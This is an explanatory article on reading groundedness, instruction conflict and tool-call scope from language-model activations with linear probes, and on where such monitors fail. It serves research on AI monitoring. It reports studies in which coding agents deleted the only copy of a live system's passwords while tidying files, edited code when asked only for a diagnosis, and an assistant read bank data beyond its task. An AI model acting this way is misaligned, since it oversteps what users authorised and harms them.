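# Reading groundedness, instruction conflict and tool-call scope from a language model's activations

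## The three judgements and how a probe reads activations

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies use these models to build services that summarise documents, answer customers and, increasingly, operate other software. The developer who trained the model, the operator who runs the service and the user who types into it can each set rules for the model, and together these rules form the model's policy. A monitor runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when the model breaks the policy.

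A monitor can work from a model's text or from its activations, which are the numbers the model computes between input and output. A growing body of research tries to recover judgements from activations with very simple classifiers. Anyone who sets a policy would want at least three such judgements: whether the sources support a claim, whether an instruction conflicts with an earlier constraint, and whether an action stays within what somebody authorised.

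Experiments on any of the three judgements can lead to different findings. A classifier may recover the judgement from the activations, the model may use the same information when it produces its output, and an alarm that relies on the classifier may catch violations in practice without giving the operator too many false alarms. Each finding needs its own evidence, and a study that shows the first can leave the other two open.

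### Groundedness, conflict and scope

A claim is grounded when the context the model received supports it. For example, a model might summarise a company report in which sales rose in 2025 by writing that sales rose that year after the company opened a factory in Poland. If the report doesn't mention a factory, the claim about the factory is ungrounded.

Such additions are common in retrieval-augmented generation, where software fetches passages and places them in the model's input before the model answers. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 answers in which human annotators marked the text that the passages do not support. In RAGTruth, GPT-4 added unsupported content in 9.3% of its answers, and weaker models did so in more than half.

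The Polish factory may well exist, in which case the claim is true but still ungrounded. If the company report misstates the sales, a faithful summary repeats the error and is grounded but false. Research on truth therefore needs a different label from research on grounding. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) takes truth to mean factuality, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false whatever text surrounds it. The same sentence would be grounded if the model were given a passage that places Denver in Vietnam.

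Two instructions conflict when no response can satisfy both. For example, an operator might require every response in JSON, a rigid notation that other programs can parse, and a user might then ask for plain prose. A demand for JSON and a request for brevity don't conflict, because a model can obey both at once. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, each with a small program that checks which instruction a response followed. Whether two instructions conflict is a separate question from which one should win. Developers generally intend the operator's instruction, which sits in a "system" message ahead of the conversation, to take precedence, but a model can follow the user's instead.

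The third judgement concerns tool calls, which are structured requests by the model to run a function, a command or an outside service, for instance to read an email or delete a file. A coding agent is a language model that works on software through such calls. Suppose a developer asks one to find out why a page loads slowly, and the agent rewrites the code when the developer had asked only for a diagnosis. Lim and Neo (2026) tested three recent models on this situation in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. In one scenario, every user message is a "how" or "why" question, so anything the agent does beyond reading exceeds the request. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, treated the questions as orders at about twice the rate of the next model.

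The rewritten code may be faultless, which is why scope and correctness need separate labels. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe a starker case. They asked four agent products to tidy a directory of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. They had done the tidying, and a test of task completion would have passed them. Qu and colleagues define an overeager operation, op, as follows:

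op ∉ A, and (Δwrite(op) ≠ ∅ or Δread(op) ∩ R ≠ ∅)

A is the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Δwrite(op) is whatever the operation changed, Δread(op) is whatever it read, and R is a list, fixed in advance, of sensitive places such as the folder that holds login keys. So an operation is overeager if it falls outside A and either changes something or reads something in R. An unauthorised read of an ordinary file doesn't count, which makes this definition narrower than the plain sense of "out of scope". An agent can also make a mistake within scope, such as opening the wrong log while looking for the cause of the slow page. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), another benchmark for agents, records direct harm separately and counts an action that crosses the boundary as unauthorised whether or not it causes harm.

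Unauthorised reading should have its own name, because it may leave no change for a later inspection to find. Yan (2026) calls it data overreach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which the day's tasks required 11. The other seven overreached in one of two ways, though a user might find either helpful. In action overreach, the assistant does something the task did not request, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. In data overreach, it reads information it was not authorised to read for the task, such as recent bank transactions when helping with the travel budget.

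Yan's participants often approved calls that went beyond the task. Some had written standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action), and all 31 of these who later saw a prompt about the airport call approved it. Yan scores every action against the assigned task, so the call still counts as overreach after the user approves it. If the person who set the task may also extend it, approval brings the call into scope from that moment on. Yan also separates authorisation from preference: booking a ride to the airport was part of the task, but a participant might still want the assistant to ask before spending money. A label for scope therefore has to specify whose permission counts, and when.

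### From tokens to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the activation or hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*). A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 32,000 vectors in this model.

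The layers do not start afresh each time. Each one adds its output to the vector that it received, so every token carries a running total through the model. This total is the residual stream:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + r(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, and r(ℓ) is what the next layer adds. That layer computes r(ℓ) from the token's own vector and, through a mechanism called attention, the vectors of earlier tokens. Attention lets one vector hold information about a long stretch of text. Marks and Tegmark, for example, traced information about a whole statement to the vectors of its last token and closing punctuation mark.

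A researcher has to choose which layer and tokens to use, and the choice limits what the result can mean. Balp-Straffon and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced anything. Rathmayr and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens in a finished answer, at a middle layer. They discard the vectors of the passages and the question, since a faithful and an unfaithful answer to the same question share them.

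A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that one can apply to such a vector. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold:

score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The researcher fits the probe's weights on labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged. Two classes are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold divides them perfectly or nearly so, meaning that a flat boundary fits between them. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more complex classifier could compute the answer itself, as Rathmayr and colleagues point out, and its success would then be weaker evidence about what the activations already contained.

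Two ways of finding the weights recur throughout this research. One is the difference of means. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ₊, average those of the negative examples to get μ₋, and subtract:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The vector θ supplies the weights, and the score of the point halfway between the two averages, θ·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2, can serve as the threshold. The other way is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

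P(positive | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The decision boundary normally lies at a probability of one half, where w·h + b equals zero.

Suppose activations have two entries instead of 4,096. The grounded claims average (2, 1) and the ungrounded ones (0, 0), so the direction is (2, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1). The threshold is the score of the midpoint, (1, 0.5), which is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. A new claim with activation (1.5, 0) scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 = 3.0, which is above 2.5, so the probe classes it as grounded. With the threshold at the midpoint, the probe picks the class whose average is nearer, and the new point is about 1.1 from the grounded average and 1.5 from the ungrounded one. A logistic regression with the same weights and b = −2.5 would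 give the claim a probability of σ(0.5), or about 0.62, so it would also class the claim as grounded, but only narrowly.

In practice logistic regression tends to settle on other weights. Marks and Tegmark trace the difference to features that vary for reasons of their own and overlap with the direction of interest. The difference of means can take account of them too, with the help of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations spread out within each class:

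θ′ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Suppose that in the toy example the second entry also varies with the topic of the text. Its variance within each class is then 4, compared with 1 for the first entry, and the two entries vary independently. The corrected direction is (2, 0.25), and the midpoint scores 2.125 on it. An activation of (0.5, 2) scores 3.0 on the plain direction, above the midpoint's 2.5, so it counts as grounded. On the corrected direction it scores 1.5 and counts as ungrounded, because most of its earlier score came from the second entry, which now has less weight. With unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, logistic regression finds this corrected direction. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test data come from the same source as the training data, since the spread may differ in other data.

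### Measures of success

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank cases in reverse. For example, if three grounded claims score 4.1, 3.0 and 2.3, and two ungrounded claims score 2.8 and 0.5, there are six pairs of one grounded and one ungrounded claim. The grounded claim scores higher in five of them (the exception is 2.3 against 2.8), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

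AUROC needs no threshold, but a working alarm does. Balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold, is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. With the threshold at 2.5, the probe gets two of the three grounded claims right and one of the two ungrounded ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. A probe can therefore rank claims fairly well and still classify them poorly. The balancing matters when one class is rare. Llama 3.1 8B followed the operator in only a tenth of the conflict trials that Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran. A rule that always predicted "the operator loses" would be right 90% of the time without using any activations, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

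These figures mean little when they are computed on the examples used to fit the probe. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training data, and when there are fewer examples than entries in the vector, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, however arbitrary. Saglam and colleagues dropped two subject areas from their study for this reason, as each had fewer than 4,000 texts. Researchers therefore test on held-out data, which are examples not used for fitting. Marks and Tegmark fitted on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, also kept all wordings of a question together, so that the probe was never tested on a reworded question from its training data. In the experiments of Rathmayr and colleagues, AUROC was between 0.087 and 0.202 lower on held-out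 answers than on training answers. The gap fell to at most 0.013 when they compressed each vector to 512 numbers before fitting.

Held-out data still resemble the training data, so a harder test is transfer, which is how well the probe does on a kind of data it was not fitted on. Jang and colleagues fitted a probe while models answered the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", and it reached an AUROC of 0.815. When they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" about the same answers, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650. It fell to 0.504 with a negated question about whether one statement follows from another, and to 0.480, no better than chance, with one about whether a response is safe. In each case the material being judged stayed the same. Some probes fail in this way because they relied on a confound, a feature that merely correlates with the label in the training data. Here much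 of the drop came from a few directions that vary with how the model has to express its answer. Removing those directions from the probe raised the AUROC for "incorrect" to 0.802.

### History

Probing began with image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded the same year by testing probes on simple, unambiguous statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. In the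 larger LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted on comparisons of numbers told true Spanish translations from false ones with over 95% accuracy. This suggested a common "truth direction", although such plain statements could not show whether the probes detected truth or common belief. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced such a direction in a one-layer toy model. It arose because true statements in the training text tended to appear alongside other true statements, so telling true from false helped the model predict what came next.

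### What a label may record

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels record, and two studies of "instruction conflict" may have labelled quite different things. The possibilities look like this for the three everyday examples:

| The label records | Summary of the company report | JSON against prose | Diagnosis of the slow page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of the input | Does the report mention a factory? | Do the two instructions exclude each other? | Did the developer ask only for a diagnosis? |
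| A property of the finished output | Does the summary contain an unsupported claim? | Is the response in JSON? | Did the agent edit a file? |
| What the model will do next | Will the summary add a claim? | Which instruction will the response follow? | Will the next call be an edit? |
| The model's own judgement | Does the model treat the claim as supported? | Does the model treat the instructions as incompatible? | Does the model treat the edit as permitted? |

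Properties of the input are often the easiest to decode. Saglam and colleagues gave chat models the same questions with and without an extra sentence, about 15 tokens long, that told the model to reason step by step. A linear classifier could distinguish the two versions almost without error from activations in the later layers. This shows that the sentence's presence can be decoded, but not whether the model obeyed it. Similarly, a probe can detect a JSON rule and a request for prose in the same input without establishing that the model recognized the conflict or how it will respond.

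The RAGTruth labels mark a finished answer as positive if any part of it lacks support. Rathmayr and colleagues predict this label from the activations of a second model, the observer, which reads the answer only after another model has written it. This is enough for a service that checks summaries before sending them out. But the probe uses none of the activations of the model that wrote the summary, so however well it scores, it cannot show whether those activations carried any sign that the content was unsupported. It also cannot give a warning before the text exists, and a warning that comes after a tool call has deleted a file is too late.

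Balp-Straffon and colleagues let the model respond, recorded which instruction it followed, and trained probes to predict that outcome from activations at the last token of the prompt. Every training trial contained a conflict, so the probes learned to distinguish conflicts the operator wins from conflicts the user wins. Their accuracy is therefore no evidence that they could detect a conflict among ordinary requests. Predicting which instruction the model will follow also doesn't show whether it represents which one should take priority, since a model that follows the user nearly every time might represent the operator's priority well or not at all.

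The model's own judgement is the hardest to label, because nobody can observe it directly. Jang and colleagues distinguish it from the verdict, which is the answer the model gives when asked, and from the benchmark label, which is the answer the dataset's makers consider right. When a model mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, its judgement is "correct" but the benchmark label is "incorrect", and a probe fitted to benchmark labels scores well by matching the label. The verdict is closer to the judgement, but it changes with the wording of the question. Jang and colleagues therefore also fitted a probe to the models' verdicts on the ordinary question and removed the directions that vary with the form of the answer. When they negated the question, this probe still recovered the original assessment, even where the new verdict expressed the opposite. This method uses the ordinary verdict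 as a stand-in for the judgement, so it depends on the model's first answer reflecting that judgement.

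## Labelled-dataset experiments on whether a claim is grounded

A researcher can test whether activations carry information about groundedness by running answers that people have checked against their sources through a model, then trying to predict the checkers' labels from the model's activations. Much of this work uses RAGTruth, whose answers come from question answering, turning structured data into prose, and summarising news, according to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026). The annotators marked statements that contradict the source or have no basis in it, and they separated evident cases from subtle ones.

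Six models from 2023 wrote the answers, all to the same prompts. Faithful and unfaithful answers to one prompt therefore share a topic, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by sorting texts by topic.

### A probe on a model that did not write the answer

Rathmayr and colleagues fitted their Grounding Probe on 15,090 of these answers and tested it on another 2,700, of which 34.9% contain something the source does not support. The procedure for the observer's activations has five steps:

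1. Join the passages, the question and the finished answer into one text and pass it through the observer once. The observer generates nothing.
2. Take the vectors at one layer near the middle of the observer, and average those that belong to the answer.
3. Standardise each entry of the average: subtract its mean over the training answers and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Keep only the 512 directions along which the standardised vectors vary most.
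5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the annotators' label from the resulting 512 numbers.

Write h for the averaged vector, μ and s for the means and standard deviations, and V for the 512 directions. Then

x = Vᵀ((h − μ) / s), and P(ungrounded) = σ(w·x + b)

The input to the final σ is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, so this is still a linear probe. The reduction to 512 numbers matters only during fitting, where it cuts the number of parameters to 513 from between 2,049 and 5,121, depending on the observer.

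The probe's AUROC varied little with the size of the observer. It was 0.879 with the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, and 0.894 with the largest, Qwen2.5 14B, which has nearly five times as many parameters. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored in between.

The averaging in step 2 made a large difference. In a smaller trial on 5,000 training answers, averaged vectors scored 0.733 to 0.803, the second-last token of the answer scored 0.632 to 0.703, and the last token of the prompt scored about 0.52. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) treats the two token positions as separate tasks, detection after the model has processed an answer and detection before the answer exists. An observer could hardly do better than chance at the last prompt token, because all six answers to a prompt share the same vector there. That position might hold more information when the model is about to write its own answer.

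Step 4 keeps the probe from memorising its training answers. Without it, the probe on the 14B observer scored only 0.801 on the test answers. A stronger penalty on large weights worked just as well, with test scores of 0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers.

### Asking the observer directly

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the answer lacked support in the context, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The three Qwen observers reached between 0.661 and 0.728, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.418, which is worse than guessing. The probe did better by at least 0.166 for every observer. They conclude that the hidden state contains information missing from the stated verdict.

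The size of that gap is uncertain because Rathmayr and colleagues wrote a single prompt and did not tune it for any of the models. Llama's below-chance score seems more likely to come from an unsuitable prompt than from an inability to tell supported text from unsupported text. They therefore treat the verdict figures as lower bounds.

The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled examples of what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported, while the prompted observer was given none. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They fitted probes on at least 100,000 question-answering examples that had no context and were labelled for correctness, then tested them on RAGTruth. These probes scored 0.642 to 0.723, about the same as the Qwen observers' stated verdicts. They also used a different layer and numeric precision from the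 Grounding Probe and lacked its reduction step, so the match may be partly coincidental. But it suggests that a good part of the Grounding Probe's lead comes from having the right labels, and less from access to activations.

### Adding a detector that reads the text

LettuceDetect is a smaller model trained on the same annotations to mark unsupported words. Its larger version scores 0.864 on the test answers when its word-level scores are turned into one score per answer. Rathmayr and colleagues combined it with the probe by a weighted average:

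combined score = 0.45 × detector score + 0.55 × probe score

With the 14B observer, this raised the AUROC to 0.924. The probe does better on summaries, scoring 0.838 against the detector's 0.746, while the detector is slightly ahead on prose written from structured data, at 0.897 against 0.880. The detector uses surface evidence, which is plentiful when an answer should repeat the entries of a record and scarcer when it paraphrases an article.

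At a fixed threshold the probe alone is less impressive. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of ungrounded answers that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 was 0.763, the detector's was 0.792, and the combination's was 0.820. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the combination's weight of 0.45 using the test answers themselves. Equal weights, which need no tuning, give an F1 of 0.804, so more than half of the combination's gain over the detector depends on the choice of weight. That choice hardly affects the AUROC.

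### Where the Grounding Probe is weak

Every observer has its lowest AUROC on summaries, from 0.770 to 0.838, compared with 0.858 to 0.880 on the other two tasks. This is inconvenient because a check on the surface of the text also misses the most on summaries.

The overall figures also benefit from the mixture of writers. The models in RAGTruth differ greatly in how often they add unsupported content, as these results for the 14B observer show:

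| Model that wrote the answer | Ungrounded answers | Text detector (AUROC) | Grounding Probe (AUROC) | Combined (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
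| All answers together | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

Based on the rates in the table, a score that only identified which model wrote each answer, ranking all of Mistral's answers as most suspect and all of GPT-4's as least, would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on the whole collection. Yet it could not tell a grounded answer from an ungrounded one by the same model. A probe that picks up a model's style raises its AUROC partly in this way, without detecting groundedness. The average of the six models' separate figures, 0.857, removes this effect and is a better guide to what the probe detects. Length is a smaller concern. It gives an AUROC of 0.664 by itself, but comparing only answers of similar length lowers the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881.

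A fixed threshold also works poorly for the models at the top of the table, which rarely give ungrounded answers. On the answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the probe's F1 falls to about 0.40. A detector that caught 60% of the ungrounded answers but was wrong in 70% of its alarms would have the same F1. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test answers are ungrounded, so the estimates for that model are rough. Newer models may well be closer to GPT-4 than to Mistral 7B in how often their answers are ungrounded, and an operator would then have to set a new threshold for them.

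The probe can still rank claims nearly as well when the text comes from a model that was not in its training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six writer models out of the training data, AUROC fell by at most about 0.02, although all six models are from the same period. Changing the observer model is riskier. The probe is meant to use activations that the observer computed with 16-bit numbers, and when the precision accidentally differed between fitting and use, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

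### Reading the model that wrote the answer

An observer can detect an unsupported claim without explaining why the writing model made it. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause inside the writing model. They suspected that a model adds unsupported content when it relies too much on knowledge stored in its weights and too little on the passages it is given. Each layer has attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which many researchers regard as a store of facts. *ReDeEP* scores the attention heads and the feed-forward networks separately.

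For the use of context, Sun and colleagues take the tenth of the context tokens to which a head attends most, average their final-layer vectors, and measure how closely the average points in the same direction as the vector of the current token. For stored knowledge, they translate the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token, once before the feed-forward network adds its output and once after. The further apart the two distributions are, the more the network has contributed. The score for token t is then

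H(t) = α × (sum of knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

The sums run over the layers and heads that correlate most strongly with unsupported answers in the training data. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on faithful answers than on unfaithful ones. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's detection AUROC was 0.746 for Llama 2 7B and 0.824 for the 13B version. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which uses hidden states without splitting them in this way, scored 0.704 and 0.803. ReDeEP's advantage was much larger on the Dolly dataset, where it scored 0.795 and 0.842 and the classifier scored 0.537 and 0.605.

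A score can go along with unsupported answers without measuring what its name suggests. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, raised this objection to ReDeEP and proposed measures that they could check. They compare the model's next-token probabilities given the real documents, P, with its probabilities given random documents, Q. If the model is using the documents, exchanging them should change its predictions. The distance between the two distributions is

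E = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u,v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u,v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u,v)

The sums run over all pairs of tokens u and v, and k(u,v) is their similarity, from 0 to 1. For example, two candidate words, "rose" and "fell", might have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves. If the real documents give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and random documents give them 0.5 each, then E is 0.16. If the real and random documents give the same probabilities, E is 0.

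LUMINA measures how much a model uses its stored knowledge by how late in its layers the prediction settles. It converts the activation at each layer into word probabilities and tracks the word that the model finally ranks highest. If that word becomes likely only in the last layers, Yeh and colleagues infer that the model added much of its own knowledge while computing the prediction.

Both measures were tested on four predictions that ought to hold, such as that context use is higher with documents than without, and higher in summarising than in answering questions. All four held in four models. With more than 65,000 tokens per test, even slight differences would be statistically significant, so the tests are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the measure's precision on any one answer.

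Unlike the Grounding Probe, ReDeEP and LUMINA can suggest how a model produced an answer, provided that they run on the model that wrote it. For instance, they might suggest that the model used little of the context and relied heavily on stored knowledge. This does not show that the model judged its claim to be unsupported. A model can recall from memory a fact that the passage also contains, or attend closely to a passage and still misread it.

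LUMINA can also run on a different model from the writer, but then it loses this advantage. Its reported AUROC of 0.857 on answers by GPT-4 and ChatGPT must come from running it on another model, because outsiders cannot read the activations of either. On answers by the same two models, the Grounding Probe averages 0.818 alone and 0.865 when combined with the text detector. None of these studies applied the Grounding Probe's method to both the writer's activations and an observer's on the same answers, so it is unknown whether the writer's activations contain information about groundedness that an observer's lack.

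### Conflicts between stored knowledge and context

If a model gives unsupported answers when its stored knowledge overrides the retrieved passages, a monitor might look for conflict between the two. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduces ProbeRAG, a system that checks each retrieved statement for such conflict and directs the model's attention to the conflicting statements. The researchers took statements that match a model's stored knowledge, made contradictory versions, and compared the activations. They report that those for agreement and conflict are linearly separable.

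Their evidence that the classes are linearly separable is weak. It consists of a two-dimensional plot in which the classes form separate clusters, and a measure of how much the two distributions differ, which tends to increase in deeper layers. The plotting method, t-SNE, distorts the original space to keep neighbours together, so a clean gap in the plot doesn't establish that a flat boundary separates the original vectors. ProbeRAG's standard probe has three layers and is not linear.

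The probe's results show that conflict can be decoded. After training on MQuAKE, a collection of facts before and after deliberate edits, the Llama 3.1 8B version correctly classified 97.3% of held-out MQuAKE statements, and its accuracy on three question-answering datasets was between 82% and 88%. However, an edit that contradicts information stored in a model often also makes a statement false, so the probe may partly detect falsehood or unfamiliarity.

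Conflict in this sense is also different from groundedness. ProbeRAG compares the passage with the model's memory, not with the answer as a test of groundedness would. A model that faithfully reports a passage that contradicts its memory gives a grounded answer. The claim about the invented factory in Poland is ungrounded even if nothing in the passage contradicts what the model knows.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the activations of three models that accept images and reason at length before they answer. They built inputs with what they call an objective conflict, where an image contradicts stored knowledge, text contradicts stored knowledge, or an image and text contradict each other. This becomes an effective conflict when the model relies on incompatible facts at some step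 of its reasoning, which happened in 78% to 90% of more than 7,500 reasoning texts. Another language model marked the passages where it happened, and the probes had to predict these marks from the activation at each token.

The linear probe had one layer, and the nonlinear one had three hidden layers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models, first for single tokens and then for the highest score within each marked passage.

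| What the probe picks out | Linear, each token | Nonlinear, each token | Linear, highest in passage | Nonlinear, highest in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0.817–0.887 | 0.955–0.958 | 0.932–0.950 | 0.972–0.992 |
| Image against stored knowledge | 0.863–0.906 | 0.904–0.928 | 0.934–0.959 | 0.945–0.965 |
| Text against stored knowledge | 0.920–0.969 | 0.850–0.887 | 0.984–0.986 | 0.932–0.953 |
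| Image against text | 0.945–0.949 | 0.941–0.969 | 0.972–0.988 | 0.978–0.991 |

Tang and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that the conflicts are approximately linearly separable. For conflicts between text and stored knowledge, the linear probe is even the better of the two. But it is clearly worse on the top row, which matters most for a monitor that has to detect whether there is any conflict. The high figures on the right also depend on having the start and end of each passage already marked, and a monitor running while a model reasons would not have those marks. In the token-by-token test that Tang and colleagues describe in detail, the probe missed 46.6% of the tokens inside conflicts.

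The types of conflict may be easier to tell apart than they seem, because each input contained exactly one type and the conflicts between text and stored knowledge did not involve the image. A probe could recognise that type largely by detecting whether the model was reasoning about an image.

### How a linear truth direction could form

Ravfogel and colleagues used a one-layer toy model to give one possible explanation of why a model would arrange information about truth along a straight line. The toy model learns from sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as a country, its capital, another country and its capital. With probability ρ both capitals are right, and otherwise both are random.

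A model that has memorised the right pairs can predict the second capital better if it notices whether the first was right. With very many possible capitals, the average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a linear truth direction to form. With ρ at 0.99, the toy model memorised the pairs within 1,000 training batches, and the direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

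The mechanism is a comparison between what the model reads and what it has stored. After reading a subject x and an attribute y, the model has added to its residual stream

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(x*) + β₁u(y*) − β₂u(y)

Here x* is the subject to which y belongs, and y* is the attribute that belongs to x. The vectors e and u represent subjects and attributes, and are all perpendicular. If the four coefficients are 1, ζ is zero for a true pair, because x* is x, y* is y, and all the terms cancel. For a false pair, no terms cancel and ζ has length 2.

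Normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each vector to a fixed length, turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. Where ζ has cancelled, the rest of the vector takes up a larger share after rescaling. As a result, the model predicts the second attribute more confidently, and a flat boundary can separate true from false sequences. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their simplified model no such boundary exists at the first attribute without normalisation.

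The account holds only if false statements occur together in real text. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events labelled as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. However, that label marks events that did not happen, and an article can truthfully report that they did not. Their test on Llama 3 8B is more relevant. Putting false sentences rather than true ones before a statement cut the model's probability for the correct ending by a factor of 4.55.

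The toy model's account of truth only partly applies to groundedness. In the toy model, "true" means that the attribute is the one seen most often with its subject in training. The model compares the text with its weights, so a summary that faithfully repeats an error in its source would count as false. The account could therefore plausibly explain ProbeRAG's results, in which a passage either matches or contradicts what the model has stored. A grounding signal would instead have to compare the passage with the answer, both of which are in the input. Attention could in principle retrieve the passage's version of a fact and cancel it against the answer's version in the same way, and a model might benefit from this if texts that misreport a source once tend to do so again. Ravfogel and colleagues did not build or test such a case.

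### What the annotations allow

A probe's measured performance depends heavily on where the labelled errors come from. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of observer probes, used deliberately generated errors. A GPT-4.1 model replaced a sentence in a news summary with one that was either faithful or contained a made-up detail, and the probe read the observer's activation at the final full stop. Its F1 was 0.99 on one news collection and 0.97 on another. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.738 to 0.763 on errors that models had made unprompted. The two studies differ in other ways, but O'Neill and colleagues warn that deliberately generated errors may have recognisable features.

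They therefore also wrote stories whose last sentence may contradict the first, such as one in which a man who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut. Overlap in wording is less helpful for judging these stories, and the F1 fell to 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter observer. When they ran a probe over a million stretches of unrelated text, repeated phrases and quotations consistently scored lowest. Grounded sentences often repeat their source, so the probe may be partly detecting repetition.

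Human annotation of natural errors avoids the first of these problems but introduces the annotators' conventions. RAGTruth's training and test answers were labelled under the same conventions, so a probe could score well on the test set by learning what these annotators chose to mark rather than groundedness. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore tested their probes, without refitting them, on another benchmark, HaluEval. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which could explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries. What the probes learned about unsupported summaries in RAGTruth therefore applied only partly to HaluEval.

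Experiments on annotated answers give good evidence that a label can be recovered from activations, and they allow a fair comparison of detectors on the same texts. Even in RAGTruth, where the six answers to each prompt share a source, the answers differ in wording, length, style and writer as well as in how well the source supports them. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so a successful probe could be using any combination of them.

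## Controlled experiments on conflicting instructions

Researchers who study conflicting instructions can write the conflict themselves, swap the two instructions, remove one of them, and use a program to check what the model did. This gives them much more control than a collection of annotated answers would. With that control, they also need to specify which question an experiment addresses, because there are at least four to ask about a conflict.

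Suppose again that an operator requires JSON and a user asks for plain prose. A monitor might need to determine whether the two instructions conflict, whether the model represents the conflict internally, which instruction the response will follow, and which one it should follow, a question settled only by the policy.

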